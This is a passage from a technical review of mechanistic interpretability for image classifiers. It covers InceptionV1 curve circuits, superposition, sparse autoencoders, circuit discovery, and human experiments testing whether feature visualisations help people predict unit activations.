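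In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their account by building curve detectors with weights they set by hand. Across a range of radii and orientations, the handmade units responded to drawn curves roughly as the originals did. According to *200 COP in MI*, a list of open research problems, the circuit has about 50,000 weights, and inserting the handmade units into InceptionV1 "(mostly)" recovered its original performance. But the handmade units coped less well than the originals with changes in colour and texture, so the account explains how the network detects a curve's shape more fully than how it tolerates those changes.

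Olah and colleagues traced more complex circuits too, though in less detail. One spans four layers and has separate pathways for dog heads facing left and right. The pathways inhibit each other at every step, and later units combine them to respond to heads facing either way. The team was surprised that training had produced such an orderly circuit, because a network could have detected dogs from a jumble of eyes, fur and snouts.

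### Units with several meanings

Such tracing is much harder when units are polysemantic, like 4e:55, the unit from the previous section that responds to cats and cars. Its synthesised images show separate whiskers, furry legs and shiny car bodies, with no obvious property in common. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them may have to account for 25 relationships.

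The car circuit suggests why such units form. A unit in module 4c detects cars from windows above wheels. In the next layer, the weights spread this car feature over several units that mostly detect dogs, and no unit detects only cars. The mixing can't be due to a failure to tell cars from dogs, because the network had already separated them. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and think it lets the network use fewer units.

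Suppose, for illustration, that one unit detects spaniels, another detects terriers and cars activate both:

| Photograph | Spaniel unit | Terrier unit | Sum minus 10, after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniel | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Terrier | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Car | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Spaniel and terrier together | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A later unit can detect the car by adding the two activations and subtracting 10. This lets two units store three features, as long as spaniels and terriers rarely appear together. Larger layers can store many more features than they have units. A layer with n units can have only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with n.

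### Recovering features with sparse autoencoders

If networks store features as directions spread over several units, researchers need a way to find those directions. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions and describes each list of activations as a sum of a few of them:

```
x ≈ b + f_1 × d_1 + f_2 × d_2 + ...
minimise  (reconstruction error) + λ × (sum of f_i × length of d_i)
```

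Here x is the list of activations, b is a learned constant, d_i is the direction for feature i and f_i is how active that feature is. The second term is a penalty that favours short descriptions. In the car example, the activations (10, 10) could be described as a spaniel plus a terrier, with a penalty of 10 + 10 = 20. With a learned car direction of (1, 1), whose length is about 1.4, the penalty is only about 14, so the autoencoder uses "car". It would also use "car" for a photograph of both dogs, because the activations are identical.

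Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied this method to the first five layers that the circuits team had studied. The ten curve units cover orientations unevenly, with two large gaps near the top of the circle of orientations and smaller ones near the bottom. Using the same kind of drawn curves as the circuits team, Gorton found new curve features that filled several of the gaps. InceptionV1 therefore has curve detectors that people had missed by looking at one unit at a time.

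The autoencoders also split up some confusing units. Unit 3b:359 responds to curves in two very different orientations, and Gorton's autoencoder described it mainly with three features, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a fault of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a higher penalty. In these, the double-curve feature was weaker and the two single-curve features were stronger. This fits the suspicion, but it also shows that the features depend on the penalty the researcher chooses.

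Another unit, 3b:376, detects boundaries and responds more strongly when there is fur on one side. It split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. Gorton inspected photographs from ten ranges of activation, so she did not judge features by their strongest examples alone. But she presented the work as a very early report based on examples, and did not systematically measure how often the features were clearer than the units.

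To save computation, Gorton at first trained the autoencoder for 3b on only the module's parallel branch with 5 × 5 filters. A later experiment on all the branches showed that many features are spread across them, so the first autoencoder must have missed some. Curve detectors were among the features most concentrated in the 5 × 5 branch, but even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight there. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continued this work and also found examples of features spread across layers. It concluded that a broader understanding of InceptionV1 would need automated methods.

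Research on language models gives further reason for caution, because the features an autoencoder finds depend on the data used to train it (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*). In one case, a feature connected with refusing requests was found in conversations but did not carry over to ordinary web text. Gorton used InceptionV1's own training photographs, a sensible choice for studying that network, but the same features might not describe its activations well on other images, for example chest X-rays.

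### Natural science or falsifiable hypotheses

Olah and colleagues expected critics to call the work too qualitative. They replied that interpretability research had no agreed methods or standards yet, and that qualitative discoveries can matter a great deal at such a stage. For example, Robert Hooke's drawings of what he saw through a microscope included the first picture of a cell and helped turn a neglected instrument into a scientific tool. Olah and colleagues argued that researchers could similarly treat a neural network as an object of natural science and make factual claims about it, instead of asking only whether a method scores well on a benchmark or helps its users.

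Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that a striking image can make people feel they understand a network whether or not the image is accurate. In one of their examples, a neuron responds to random noise, but an algorithm that searches for the neuron's ideal input may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images that activate the neuron in practice. They also warn that even an accurate picture of one neuron doesn't show that the neuron matters to the network.

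They rank hypotheses from very weak to strong:

- Very weak: neurons that detect features are "the foundation" of how the network works. This is too vague to test.
- Weak: such neurons exist. This can be false, but proving it explains little.
- Average: ablating such neurons lowers the network's accuracy.
- Strong: ablating neurons that detect a particular feature, such as curves, lowers accuracy on images with that feature, and does so in proportion to how selective the neurons are. A rival hypothesis is that the network relies more on features spread across neurons, in which case removing a direction should do more damage than removing single neurons.

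Both sides want falsifiable claims. Olah and colleagues say that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. The dispute is partly over which claims need testing. Whether a unit detects curves is a separate question from whether InceptionV1 needs that unit to recognise a clock.

On the first question, several of the seven arguments provide good evidence. The drawn curves and rotated photographs tested specific predictions that could have failed, and the test with angles compared two explanations. The claim that the units jointly cover all orientations partly failed because the tests revealed gaps. Feature visualisation and dataset examples are weaker evidence that curve detectors exist. People chose the regularisers to make the images readable, and the photographs can contain other things besides curves, such as clocks. Labelling photographs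 from the whole range of activations strengthened the argument from dataset examples, though it also produced the awkward 45% figure.

The arguments from implementation and use rest on reading the weights after training, and a person who already believes that a unit detects curves may easily find a pattern that fits. A proper test would be to predict the effect of editing the weights, then edit them and check. The handwritten circuit comes close to such a test, because an incorrect account of the algorithm would probably have produced units that behaved differently from the trained ones.

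None of the seven arguments, as Olah and colleagues state them, reaches even the "average" level, because none measures how much the network's accuracy depends on the curve detectors. The closest is the report that the handmade units mostly recovered the original performance, but that result means little unless we know how well InceptionV1 performs with the curve units switched off and not replaced. Gorton's extra curve features make the comparison in the "strong" hypothesis especially relevant, since ablating the ten well-known units might leave other curve information intact.

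Leavitt and Morcos support their doubts with experiments on class selectivity, which measures how much a neuron's response varies between classes. In work they cite, ablating highly selective neurons did no more damage than ablating others. Because ablation removes a neuron from a network that was trained with it, they also trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. They found that these networks could largely do without it and sometimes performed better. These results are evidence against treating a "dog neuron" as essential, but they are less relevant to curve detectors, which respond to clocks, cups, wheels and many other classes.

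In 2026, Lee and colleagues applied the same standard to newer work. They judged that causal and mechanistic methods meet it better than heat maps or pictures of units do, and that the hypotheses these methods produce are weakly to moderately falsifiable. However, they noted that changing one supposed feature often affects several behaviours, and that several features may seem to explain the same behaviour.

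### Automated circuit discovery

The circuits team expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months. Researchers can't study all of the network's thousands of channels by hand. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) praises the hand-traced circuits as a template but extracts circuits by pruning, which means removing parts of a network while trying to preserve a chosen feature.

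Automated methods have had some success at finding circuits that people had traced by hand. One method, which scores connections between layers, recovered all four units in the car circuit (three in module 4b and one in 4c) and found more car-detecting units in all three layers studied. These additional units could be parts of the circuit that people had overlooked, but comparing the results with the hand-traced circuit cannot show whether they matter.

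Other researchers test whether a circuit still works by itself. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* describes an algorithm that extracts a circuit for each of AlexNet's 1,000 classes by removing the connections that contribute least to the class. The median circuit needed 5.0% of the connections to reach 85% of the unpruned network's score on a new measure called circuit substitution accuracy. A circuit of that size is still far too large for a person to read weight by weight.

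Stability is another concern. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, note that replacing a few example images with equally good ones can change the circuit that an algorithm finds. Their method repeats the search 1,000 times, each time deleting every example image with a probability of 60%. It keeps a channel only if the evidence shows that the search would select it more than 95% of the time. For a selection threshold τ and a deletion probability p, the decision to include a channel is then guaranteed, with 99.9% confidence, to survive r changes to the example images:

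```
r = ln(1.5 - τ) / ln(p), rounded down
```

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, this gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers one added, removed or replaced image. Deleting 90% of the images each time would raise r to 5, but would leave the search with far fewer examples.

Anani and colleagues tested circuits for 100 ImageNet classes in a ResNet-101. They set all channels outside a circuit to zero and measured how often the remaining network recognised images of the circuit's own class. They compared their circuits with ordinary ones, which keep the highest-scoring channels from a single search. For each collection of images, the table gives the accuracy at the best circuit size, with the share of channels kept in brackets:

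| Test images | Whole network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
| ImageNet-C, corrupted images | 57% | 72% (70%) | 92% (42%) |
| OOD-CV, unusual conditions | 20% | 73% (40%) | 93% (27%) |
| ImageNet-A, difficult photographs | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |

The certified circuits were smaller and more accurate than ordinary circuits. When the team repeated the search on a different image collection, the certified circuits also tended to overlap more with the original ones than ordinary circuits did. The exception was ImageNet-O, where results for both methods varied widely.

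However, these accuracies are a poor measure of faithfulness. The team tested a crocodile circuit only on pictures of crocodiles, so a circuit that output "crocodile" for every image would score 100%. Removing channels that support other classes could therefore be enough to raise the score. On ImageNet-A, the whole network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits were right 94% of the time. A faithful circuit should reproduce the network's mistakes as well as its correct answers, so the large improvement suggests that the circuits compute something different.

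Anani and colleagues mention a competing approach, which certifies that a circuit stays faithful when the input image changes slightly. This approach addresses faithfulness more directly, but so far it works only for small networks and simple image datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10.

A stable circuit can also omit the shortcuts that an auditor most wants to find. In the circuit for digital watches, the certified channels responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the excluded channels responded to hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues count this as a success because wrists are a spurious cue. But if the whole network uses wrists to recognise watches, the certified circuit omits that shortcut.

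## Experiments on whether people can predict a unit's response

Tracing a circuit by hand takes months, so most people who want to know what a unit does look at pictures that activate it. If such a picture explains the unit, someone who has studied the picture should be able to predict how the unit will respond to a new image. Researchers can compare the accuracy of these predictions with chance, or with the accuracy of people who saw different pictures or none. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, defines the utility of an explanation as the probability of a correct prediction with the explanation minus the probability without it.

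### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, were the first to run such an experiment on units in the middle of a network. They used InceptionV1 and averaged each unit's activation over all positions, before the ReLU, so that it could be negative. A trial in their main experiment went as follows:

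1. The right side of the screen showed nine reference images that strongly activate the unit, and the left side showed nine that push its activation as low as possible. All 18 were either images synthesised with the 2017 method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, or photographs from ImageNet.
2. Two new photographs appeared in the middle. One came from near the top of the unit's ranking of 50,000 photographs and the other from the very bottom.
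3. The participant chose the photograph that they thought activated the unit more strongly, and rated their confidence from 1 to 3.
4. The screen revealed the correct answer, so people could learn from their mistakes.

Guessing would be right half the time. Ten people who knew about CNNs took part in the first experiment. They did about as well as guessing when they had no reference images. A second experiment, with 23 people and different units, varied the number of references:

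| Reference images | Synthesised | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, nine strong and nine weak | 82% | 92% |
| Second experiment, nine strong and nine weak | 72% | 91% |
| Second experiment, one strong | 64% | 73% |

The synthesised images clearly helped, but the photographs, which the researchers included only as a baseline, helped more. In the first experiment, people shown photographs were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

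The test may favour photographs, because the two images in the middle are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. This is reasonable for someone who will use the classifier on ordinary photographs, but it leaves largely open whether synthesised images can reveal responses that the photographs in a data set would never show. The synthesised images activated the units about ten times as strongly as the photographs, so they may depict something that rarely occurs in real pictures. Stopping the optimisation early removed this difference, but the resulting images hardly resembled anything meaningful.

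The second experiment compared ten experts with 13 lay people and found no significant difference, although a moderate one could go undetected in groups this small. Borowski and colleagues also checked whether the units shown in publications are unusually easy to understand. In their first experiment, people did slightly better on nine units hand-picked for their clear images than on 36 random ones. The difference was significant only when the team combined the results for synthesised images and photographs (p = 0.035). Selection therefore seems to slightly exaggerate how interpretable units are.

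All these figures are close to the best that people could do, because the researchers made the task as easy as they could. The two photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's range, so someone with only a vague idea of the unit could often tell them apart.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Suppose one unit responds to dogs' eyes and another to dogs' fur. The photographs that activate them most would look much the same, and a participant who concluded that both units detect "dogs" would correctly predict that each responds more to a dog than to a lorry. But covering the dog's eyes would lower the first unit's activation and barely change the second's. To predict this, a participant has to know which part of the dog causes each unit's response.

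Feature visualisation should have an advantage here if it isolates causes as intended. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this with 18 units of InceptionV1 in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took photographs that strongly activated a unit and moved a plain square of 90 × 90 pixels across each one. They kept two copies of each photograph, one with the square where it lowered the activation most and one where it lowered it least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more strongly.

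The team recruited participants online and analysed five groups of 50, which differed in the reference images they saw. One group saw synthesised images, another saw photographs, and a third saw some of each. The fourth saw photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch, and the fifth saw no reference images.

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Synthesised | about 68% |
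| Photographs, mixed or blurred | 66% to 67% |
| None | 60% |

The synthesised images therefore raised the score by about eight percentage points, and the alternatives did almost as well. That gain may overstate what people learned about the units. A rule that always kept the main object visible, without any reference images, was right 63% of the time, as was a rule that favoured covering the patch with the least contrast.

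Careless participants are unlikely to explain the low scores. The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, and two of the researchers answered all the trials themselves but scored only one to six points higher. The task also has limits, because a fixed square may cover only part of the feature or several features at once. Some pairs had nearly equal activations, and people tended to do better when the difference was larger. A score of 68% could therefore reflect a fair understanding of some units and almost none of others. But if synthesised images isolate causes better than photographs do, this experiment should have been well suited to detecting it, and the difference was at most two points.

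These results apply to the synthesis method of 2017. Fel and colleagues later used a version of the occlusion task to test MACO, and reported that its images helped people more than the older synthesised images did. Görgün and colleagues' user study likewise favoured VITAL's images. Both teams tested their own methods, and an improvement over older synthesised images does not show an advantage over photographs.

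### Nine models compared

Newer networks might have units that are easier to understand. A larger network has room to represent each feature with its own unit, and one trained on more photographs might rely on features closer to those that people use. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this idea by repeating the experiment in which people choose between two photographs, using nine models. The smallest was GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), with 6.8 million weights, and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

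More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and about 76,000 of those responses passed the quality checks. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every model, and most differences between models were not significant. People did no better on any of the newer models than on GoogLeNet, and did somewhat worse on ConvNeXt and the vision transformers. Synthesised images were less helpful than photographs for all the models tested with both.

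The team then made the task slightly harder for two of the models, a ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on pictures with captions. They kept the same reference images but chose the two photographs in the middle from less extreme points in the unit's range. In the first step, the stronger photograph came from the 99th percentile, so it still activated the unit more than about 99% of photographs did. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthesised references it fell almost to chance.

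This seems to me more damaging than the comparison between models. People who use pictures to explain a unit usually want to know what it does across ordinary images, and hardly any of those produce activations as extreme as the reference images do. The harder task would be unfair if a unit switched to a different behaviour at the top of its range. Zimmermann and colleagues found no sign of this in the distribution of activations, which had a single peak and tapered off smoothly. However, a smooth distribution doesn't rule out a gradual change in what the unit responds to. For instance, the weaker activations of the curve detector 3b:379 were much harder to interpret than its strongest ones.

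Some units were much easier to understand than others in the same network, and the researchers could not find out why. They tested whether the easy units were active in one small part of the image or for only a few images, but neither property predicted the scores.

### Replacing the participants with an algorithm

Testing every unit of GoogLeNet in this way would cost about $25,000, so several groups looked for a substitute for human judges. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) used an existing measure of image similarity, LPIPS, to choose between the two photographs. These choices agreed with people's for the early layers of a ResNet-50, but less well for later ones. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) instead scores how clearly a unit's strongest examples share a theme and whether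 they have several distinct themes, and compares these scores with human judgements.

The most extensive attempt is the Machine Interpretability Score, which Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) introduced in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. It uses DreamSim, a network that rates how similar two images look and whose training included human judgements of similarity. For each of the two photographs q, the algorithm computes

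```
D(q) = (average similarity of q to the strong references)
       - (average similarity of q to the weak references)
```

and then estimates the probability of a correct choice:

```
p = 1 / (1 + exp(-α × (D(strong photograph) - D(weak photograph))))
```

The constant α sets how quickly confidence rises with the difference in similarity. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 pairs of photographs.

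Suppose the strong photograph has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, so its D is 0.3. The weak photograph has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45, so its D is −0.1. The difference is 0.4, and with α = 6 the probability of a correct choice is about 0.92. (Zimmermann and colleagues give α as 0.16, but their formula could then never produce a score above about 0.65, and they report averages of 0.99. They presumably divide by 0.16, which is the same as multiplying by about 6.)

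The team chose α using 5% of the units from the 2023 study. Across the whole study, the automated and human scores correlated at 0.98 for averages over models and 0.80 for single units. The human scores are noisy because each unit has about 30 answers, so even a perfect method would reach a correlation of only about 0.82 for single units.

A better test was to predict human scores before collecting them. The researchers scored the untested units of GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, and picked the 42 highest and 42 lowest in each network. Then 236 new people did the task. As predicted, performance was best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, and performance on the randomly chosen units from the earlier study fell in between.

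The researchers could now score more than 70 million units in 835 models, and found that more accurate classifiers tended to have less interpretable units. Interpretability scores also fell within a network during training as its accuracy rose. The 2023 study had found no such trend with photographs, but it tested only nine models.

DreamSim has no access to the network it scores and no information about what a unit is. It succeeds by matching pictures, and because its results agree so closely with people's, people may be doing much the same. A high score would then mean that the photographs at the top of a unit's range look alike and differ from those at the bottom, but people might still be unable to say what the unit detects or how it responds to the photographs in between.

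Zimmermann and colleagues hope that researchers can train networks to have more interpretable units by optimising for the score. But this training might raise the score by making a unit's most extreme photographs look more alike, without making the unit easier to understand on ordinary ones.

### Correct answers by elimination

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, point out that people can choose the right photograph without understanding the unit. In one of their examples, the weak references all show corn, and so does one of the photographs in the middle. A participant can rule that one out and choose the other without knowing what the strong references have in common. Some participants in the 2020 experiments had already described this strategy, and Borowski and colleagues admitted they were often surprised when people chose correctly.

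To measure the effect, Colin and colleagues repeated the task for two of the nine models, a ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32. They replaced the strong references with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000, which contain almost no information about what activates it. If the task measured only understanding, people should have scored 50%.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
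|---|---|---|
| Original study, strong references | 83% | 80% |
| Control, uninformative references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference in percentage points | 23.0 | 26.4 |

Both control scores were significantly above chance, and they differed between the models. ResNet-50 scored higher in the original study, but ViT-B/32 scored higher once the control scores were subtracted. Colin and colleagues conclude that raw scores from this task can't be used to rank models.

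That conclusion is sound, but the new ranking is no more reliable than the old one, which rested on a small difference of three points. Subtraction is only one way to correct for elimination. Another is to assume that people recognise the feature in some share of the trials and do as well as the control group in the rest. That share is (83 − 60) / (100 − 60), or 57.5%, for ResNet-50 and 56.9% for ViT-B/32, so the two models are practically tied.

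The problem affects the earlier results to different degrees. Borowski and colleagues used the same weak photographs or synthesised images to make their task easier, so elimination probably accounts for some of the 82% and 92%. Their group without references could not reveal this, because it had no weak references to use for elimination. But when they showed only one strong image, which rules out this strategy, people still did better with photographs (73%) than with synthesised images (64%). The occlusion experiment used no weak references, and its control group measured how well people could do by other means. The automated score compares each photograph with both the weak and the strong references, so elimination can raise it too.

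### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that participants cannot solve by eliminating a wrong answer. In both, participants study one feature through an image synthesised with MACO, nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, and heat maps showing where it is active in each. In the first task, they click on the place in a new photograph where they expect the feature to be active. In the second, they describe the feature in a short sentence and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

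The team took features from sparse autoencoders instead of single units so that each would be less likely to mix several meanings. To compare the models fairly, they chose one photograph from each of 559 broad categories and tested the three features that mattered most to each model's classification of it. They tested six vision transformers and no CNNs. Two had been trained on labelled photographs. The other four (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP) were foundation models, which are trained on large collections without such labels and then adapted to many tasks.

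A click gets a higher score the more active the feature is at that place, according to a heat map of the new photograph. The score depends on the percentage of pixels with a lower value than the one clicked. The average value of the map counts as 0.5. If 70% of the pixels lie below the average, a click on a pixel that beats 85% of them is halfway between the average and the maximum, so it scores 0.75. (Colin and colleagues call 0.5 the chance level, but someone who clicked at random on this map would average only 0.4.)

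For the descriptions, the researchers used two measures. Plausibility is how well CLIP, used here as a judge, matches the description to the parts of the photographs where the feature is active. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are. The table shows the median results from 377 participants, with the clicks on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Model | Clicks | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
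|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled, small | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Labelled, standard | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People understood the features of the standard labelled model better than those of any of the four foundation models, which are all about the same size. DINOv2 is the most worrying case because people were more confident in their descriptions of its features than of any other model's, but agreed with one another least and did worst at pointing. Some descriptions of single features were also confident but inaccurate. People who feel sure what a unit detects after inspecting it therefore have little reason to trust that feeling without testing a prediction.

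The ranking by clicks depends partly on the heat maps that serve as the correct answer. When the team scored the same clicks with a different heat-map method, the standard labelled model stayed first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and the small labelled model fell from second place to fourth. Colin and colleagues describe the broad order as preserved, which is fair for the best model and the two worst but not for those in between. The descriptions rely on heat maps in a somewhat different way, since the researchers used them to crop the photographs. Both measures still favour the labelled models.

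Features that were active in a small area were easier to understand than diffuse ones. Across the six models, the correlation between how localized the features were and the click scores was 0.91. A model's accuracy on ImageNet did not significantly predict how well people understood its features. The correlations with accuracy were between −0.48 and −0.60, in the same direction as the decline that Zimmermann and colleagues found across 835 models, but six models are too few to establish a trend of that size.

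### Predicting a classifier from heat maps

Researchers have run similar tests on heat maps, usually asking people to predict the classifier's answer rather than a unit's activation, with mixed results. An overview by Borowski and colleagues includes a study by Shen and Huang (2020) in which Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and a third method did not help people guess which wrong label a classifier had chosen. In another, by Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), gradient maps did not help either, and faulty maps did not reduce people's trust. Biessmann and Refiano (2019) found that heat maps helped, but people were most confident with Guided Backpropagation, whose maps barely change when the network's weights are random.

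Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested several heat-map methods with 1,150 participants. People first saw photographs with the classifier's answers and the heat maps, then predicted its answers for new photographs without maps. The maps helped when a classifier relied on the background to tell huskies from wolves, and when people had to learn how a classifier distinguished unfamiliar kinds of leaf. None of the methods helped people predict the mistakes of a classifier trained on ImageNet. A heat map can draw attention to snow behind a wolf, but it is less informative if the classifier relies on the same part of the animal for both classes it confuses. The usual faithfulness scores also poorly predicted which methods helped people.

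In *HIVE* (2022), Kim, Meister and colleagues asked nearly 1,000 people to judge single predictions using explanations, including Grad-CAM maps. The explanations made people trust even incorrect predictions, and did not let them reliably tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. In the dog-breed experiment described earlier, however, SmoothGrad maps made people less willing to recommend a faulty classifier. Those participants were judging the classifier as a whole. Maps that repeatedly highlight the background give people a reason to doubt it, which a single map may not.

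## Whether synthesised images are processed like photographs

In most of the experiments on InceptionV1, people predicted a unit's response better after studying photographs than after studying synthesised images. One possible reason is that the network processes the two kinds of image differently. An image synthesised for a cat class might raise the cat score through features that photographs of cats don't contain. Even if that image looked like a cat, it would then reveal little about how the network recognises real cats.

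In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), Robert Geirhos, Roland Zimmermann, Blair Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether networks process synthesised images in the same way as photographs. Heat maps already had a basic reliability test, which randomises the network's weights, and the team wanted a similar one for feature visualisation.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

The team chose class units in the last layer of InceptionV1 because the training labels define what each unit should respond to. They synthesised images for these units with the standard method from 2017 and recorded the activations in all earlier layers. If an image synthesised for a cat class shows what the network detects in real cats, it should activate roughly the same parts of those layers as photographs of cats do.

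To compare two lists of activations, the team used Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if both lists have the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose a layer had only five activations:

| Image | Activations | Correlation with the first cat |
|---|---|---|
| First cat photograph | 9, 7, 4, 2, 0 | |
| Second cat photograph | 8, 9, 3, 1, 2 | 0.8 |
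| Aeroplane photograph | 3, 1, 8, 6, 0 | 0.2 |
| Synthesised cat | 20, 90, 40, 60, 0 | 0.3 |

For n values, the correlation is

```
1 - 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² - 1))
```

The first cat's activations have the ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the second cat's have 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four of the ranks differ by 1, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 4/120 = 0.8. The synthesised cat's high activations don't affect its correlation, which is useful because synthesised images usually activate units far more strongly than photographs do.

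The team then rescaled the results for each layer so that 1 means as alike as two photographs of the same class and 0 means as alike as photographs of different classes. The synthesised cat in the example scores (0.3 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2), or about 0.17, so this layer responds to it almost as it would to a photograph of a different class.

In InceptionV1, the score stayed near 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers and then rose. The low scores extended well beyond the early layers, where differences in colour and fine texture would be unsurprising. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation showed the same pattern.

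Comparing all the photographs in ImageNet's validation set across 138 layers and sub-layers would have taken about 1,800 years. The team instead drew ten classes at random, synthesised ten images for each, and computed only a fraction of the possible rank correlations. They left out any image the network misclassified.

The synthesised images might be processed differently only because they are unfamiliar to the network. To test this, the researchers repeated the comparison with two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has new photographs of the ImageNet classes, on which classifiers typically lose 10% to 15% in accuracy, and NINCO shows only things outside those classes. In both collections, photographs of the same class still resembled one another more than the synthesised images resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. Moderate unfamiliarity therefore can't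 explain the result. The researchers acknowledge that the synthesised images may still be much less familiar to the network than anything in NINCO.

### How far the result reaches

*Don't trust your eyes* concludes that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. The experiment supports this for one method applied to the class units of one network. It did not test units in the middle of the network, such as the curve detectors in module 3b, and images synthesised for those units pass through far fewer layers where their processing could diverge from that of natural images. The rise in similarity in the last third is weak evidence that the network processes synthesised images like photographs, because the algorithm made them to activate a last-layer unit. Two images can produce similar activations there even if earlier layers process them differently.

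The comparison also covers every value in a layer, up to 802,816 of them, so it depends on where features are as well as which ones are present. A synthesised image that repeats a cat's eye across the frame would score poorly against photographs with one cat in the middle, even if the network uses the same eye detectors for both. Later layers have coarser grids, and this alone could account for some of the rise.

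Backgrounds also affect the score. Photographs of aeroplanes often share a blue sky, which makes them more alike. A synthesised image that left out the sky because the unit ignores it would score lower, even though synthesis is meant to isolate what causes the unit to respond. The researchers describe the opposite error. If all the cows in the training data stand on grass and a unit responds only to the grass, a realistic synthesised image of a cow on grass would pass the test without revealing that the unit ignores the cow. They therefore regard passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for an image to be reliable.

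Other methods produce images that are processed more like photographs. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a photograph instead of random noise and adjusts it for 100 steps to raise its class score. In a similar test, the altered photographs correlated more closely with other photographs of their class, excluding their own starting photographs, than those photographs did with one another. So optimising an image doesn't necessarily send it down a different path through the network, though these images had the advantage of starting as photographs.

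Görgün and colleagues plotted activations from the layer before the class scores for five breeds of dog. Real photographs formed five separate clusters. Images made with the 2017 method all fell at a single point away from these clusters, while VITAL's images fell in the middle of the right ones. This result is close to what VITAL optimises for, since it copies activation statistics from real photographs. DeepInversion, an older method that also uses such statistics, reached the right clusters too, but people could hardly recognise a dog in its images.

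Two other methods search for a text prompt, which a diffusion model then turns into an image. Zhou and colleagues argue that reducing an image to words loses information, and that the loss is worse for units inside the network than for whole classes.

### What a maximum leaves open

A better algorithm might fix the differences in processing, but a limitation would remain. An image that maximises a unit's activation shows where the activation peaks, and many different units can have the same peak. Here are two units, A and B, that each respond to a single number between 0 and 1, such as the brightness of a pixel. An asterisk marks the points they share:

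```
1.00                     B    B    B    B    *
0.75                B                   A
0.50           B                   A
0.25      B                   A
0.00 *    A    A    A    A
     0         0.25      0.5       0.75      1
```

Each needs only one ReLU. A is ReLU(2x − 1), and B is 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x). Black gives both units their lowest activation and white gives both their highest, so they can have identical visualisations. For a mid-grey pixel, A outputs 0 and B outputs 1. (The flat stretches mean that other pixels tie for the extremes. Tilting them slightly would remove the ties and leave most of the gap.)

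*Don't trust your eyes* turns this into a general result. Suppose a user knows the images that give a unit f its lowest and highest activations, as well as those two activations, f_min and f_max. The user then applies some rule D to predict the activation for every other image. The error below is the largest one that D makes on any image:

```
Proposition 1:  some rule D has an error of at most
                (f_max - f_min) / 2 for every unit f

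Theorem 1:      for every rule D and every unit f, there is a unit f'
                with the same visualisation as f, on which D has an
                error of at least (f_max - f_min) / 2
```

The rule in Proposition 1 is to always guess halfway between the extremes. For A and B, that guess is 0.5, which is never off by more than 0.5. Theorem 1 implies that no use of the visualisation can guarantee a smaller error. For example, predicting 0.1 for mid-grey would be more accurate for A but off by 0.9 for B.

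Knowing more about the unit helps surprisingly little. The researchers also asked whether a user could at least tell which extreme an activation is closer to:

| What the user knows about the unit | Can predict activations | Can tell which extreme is closer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
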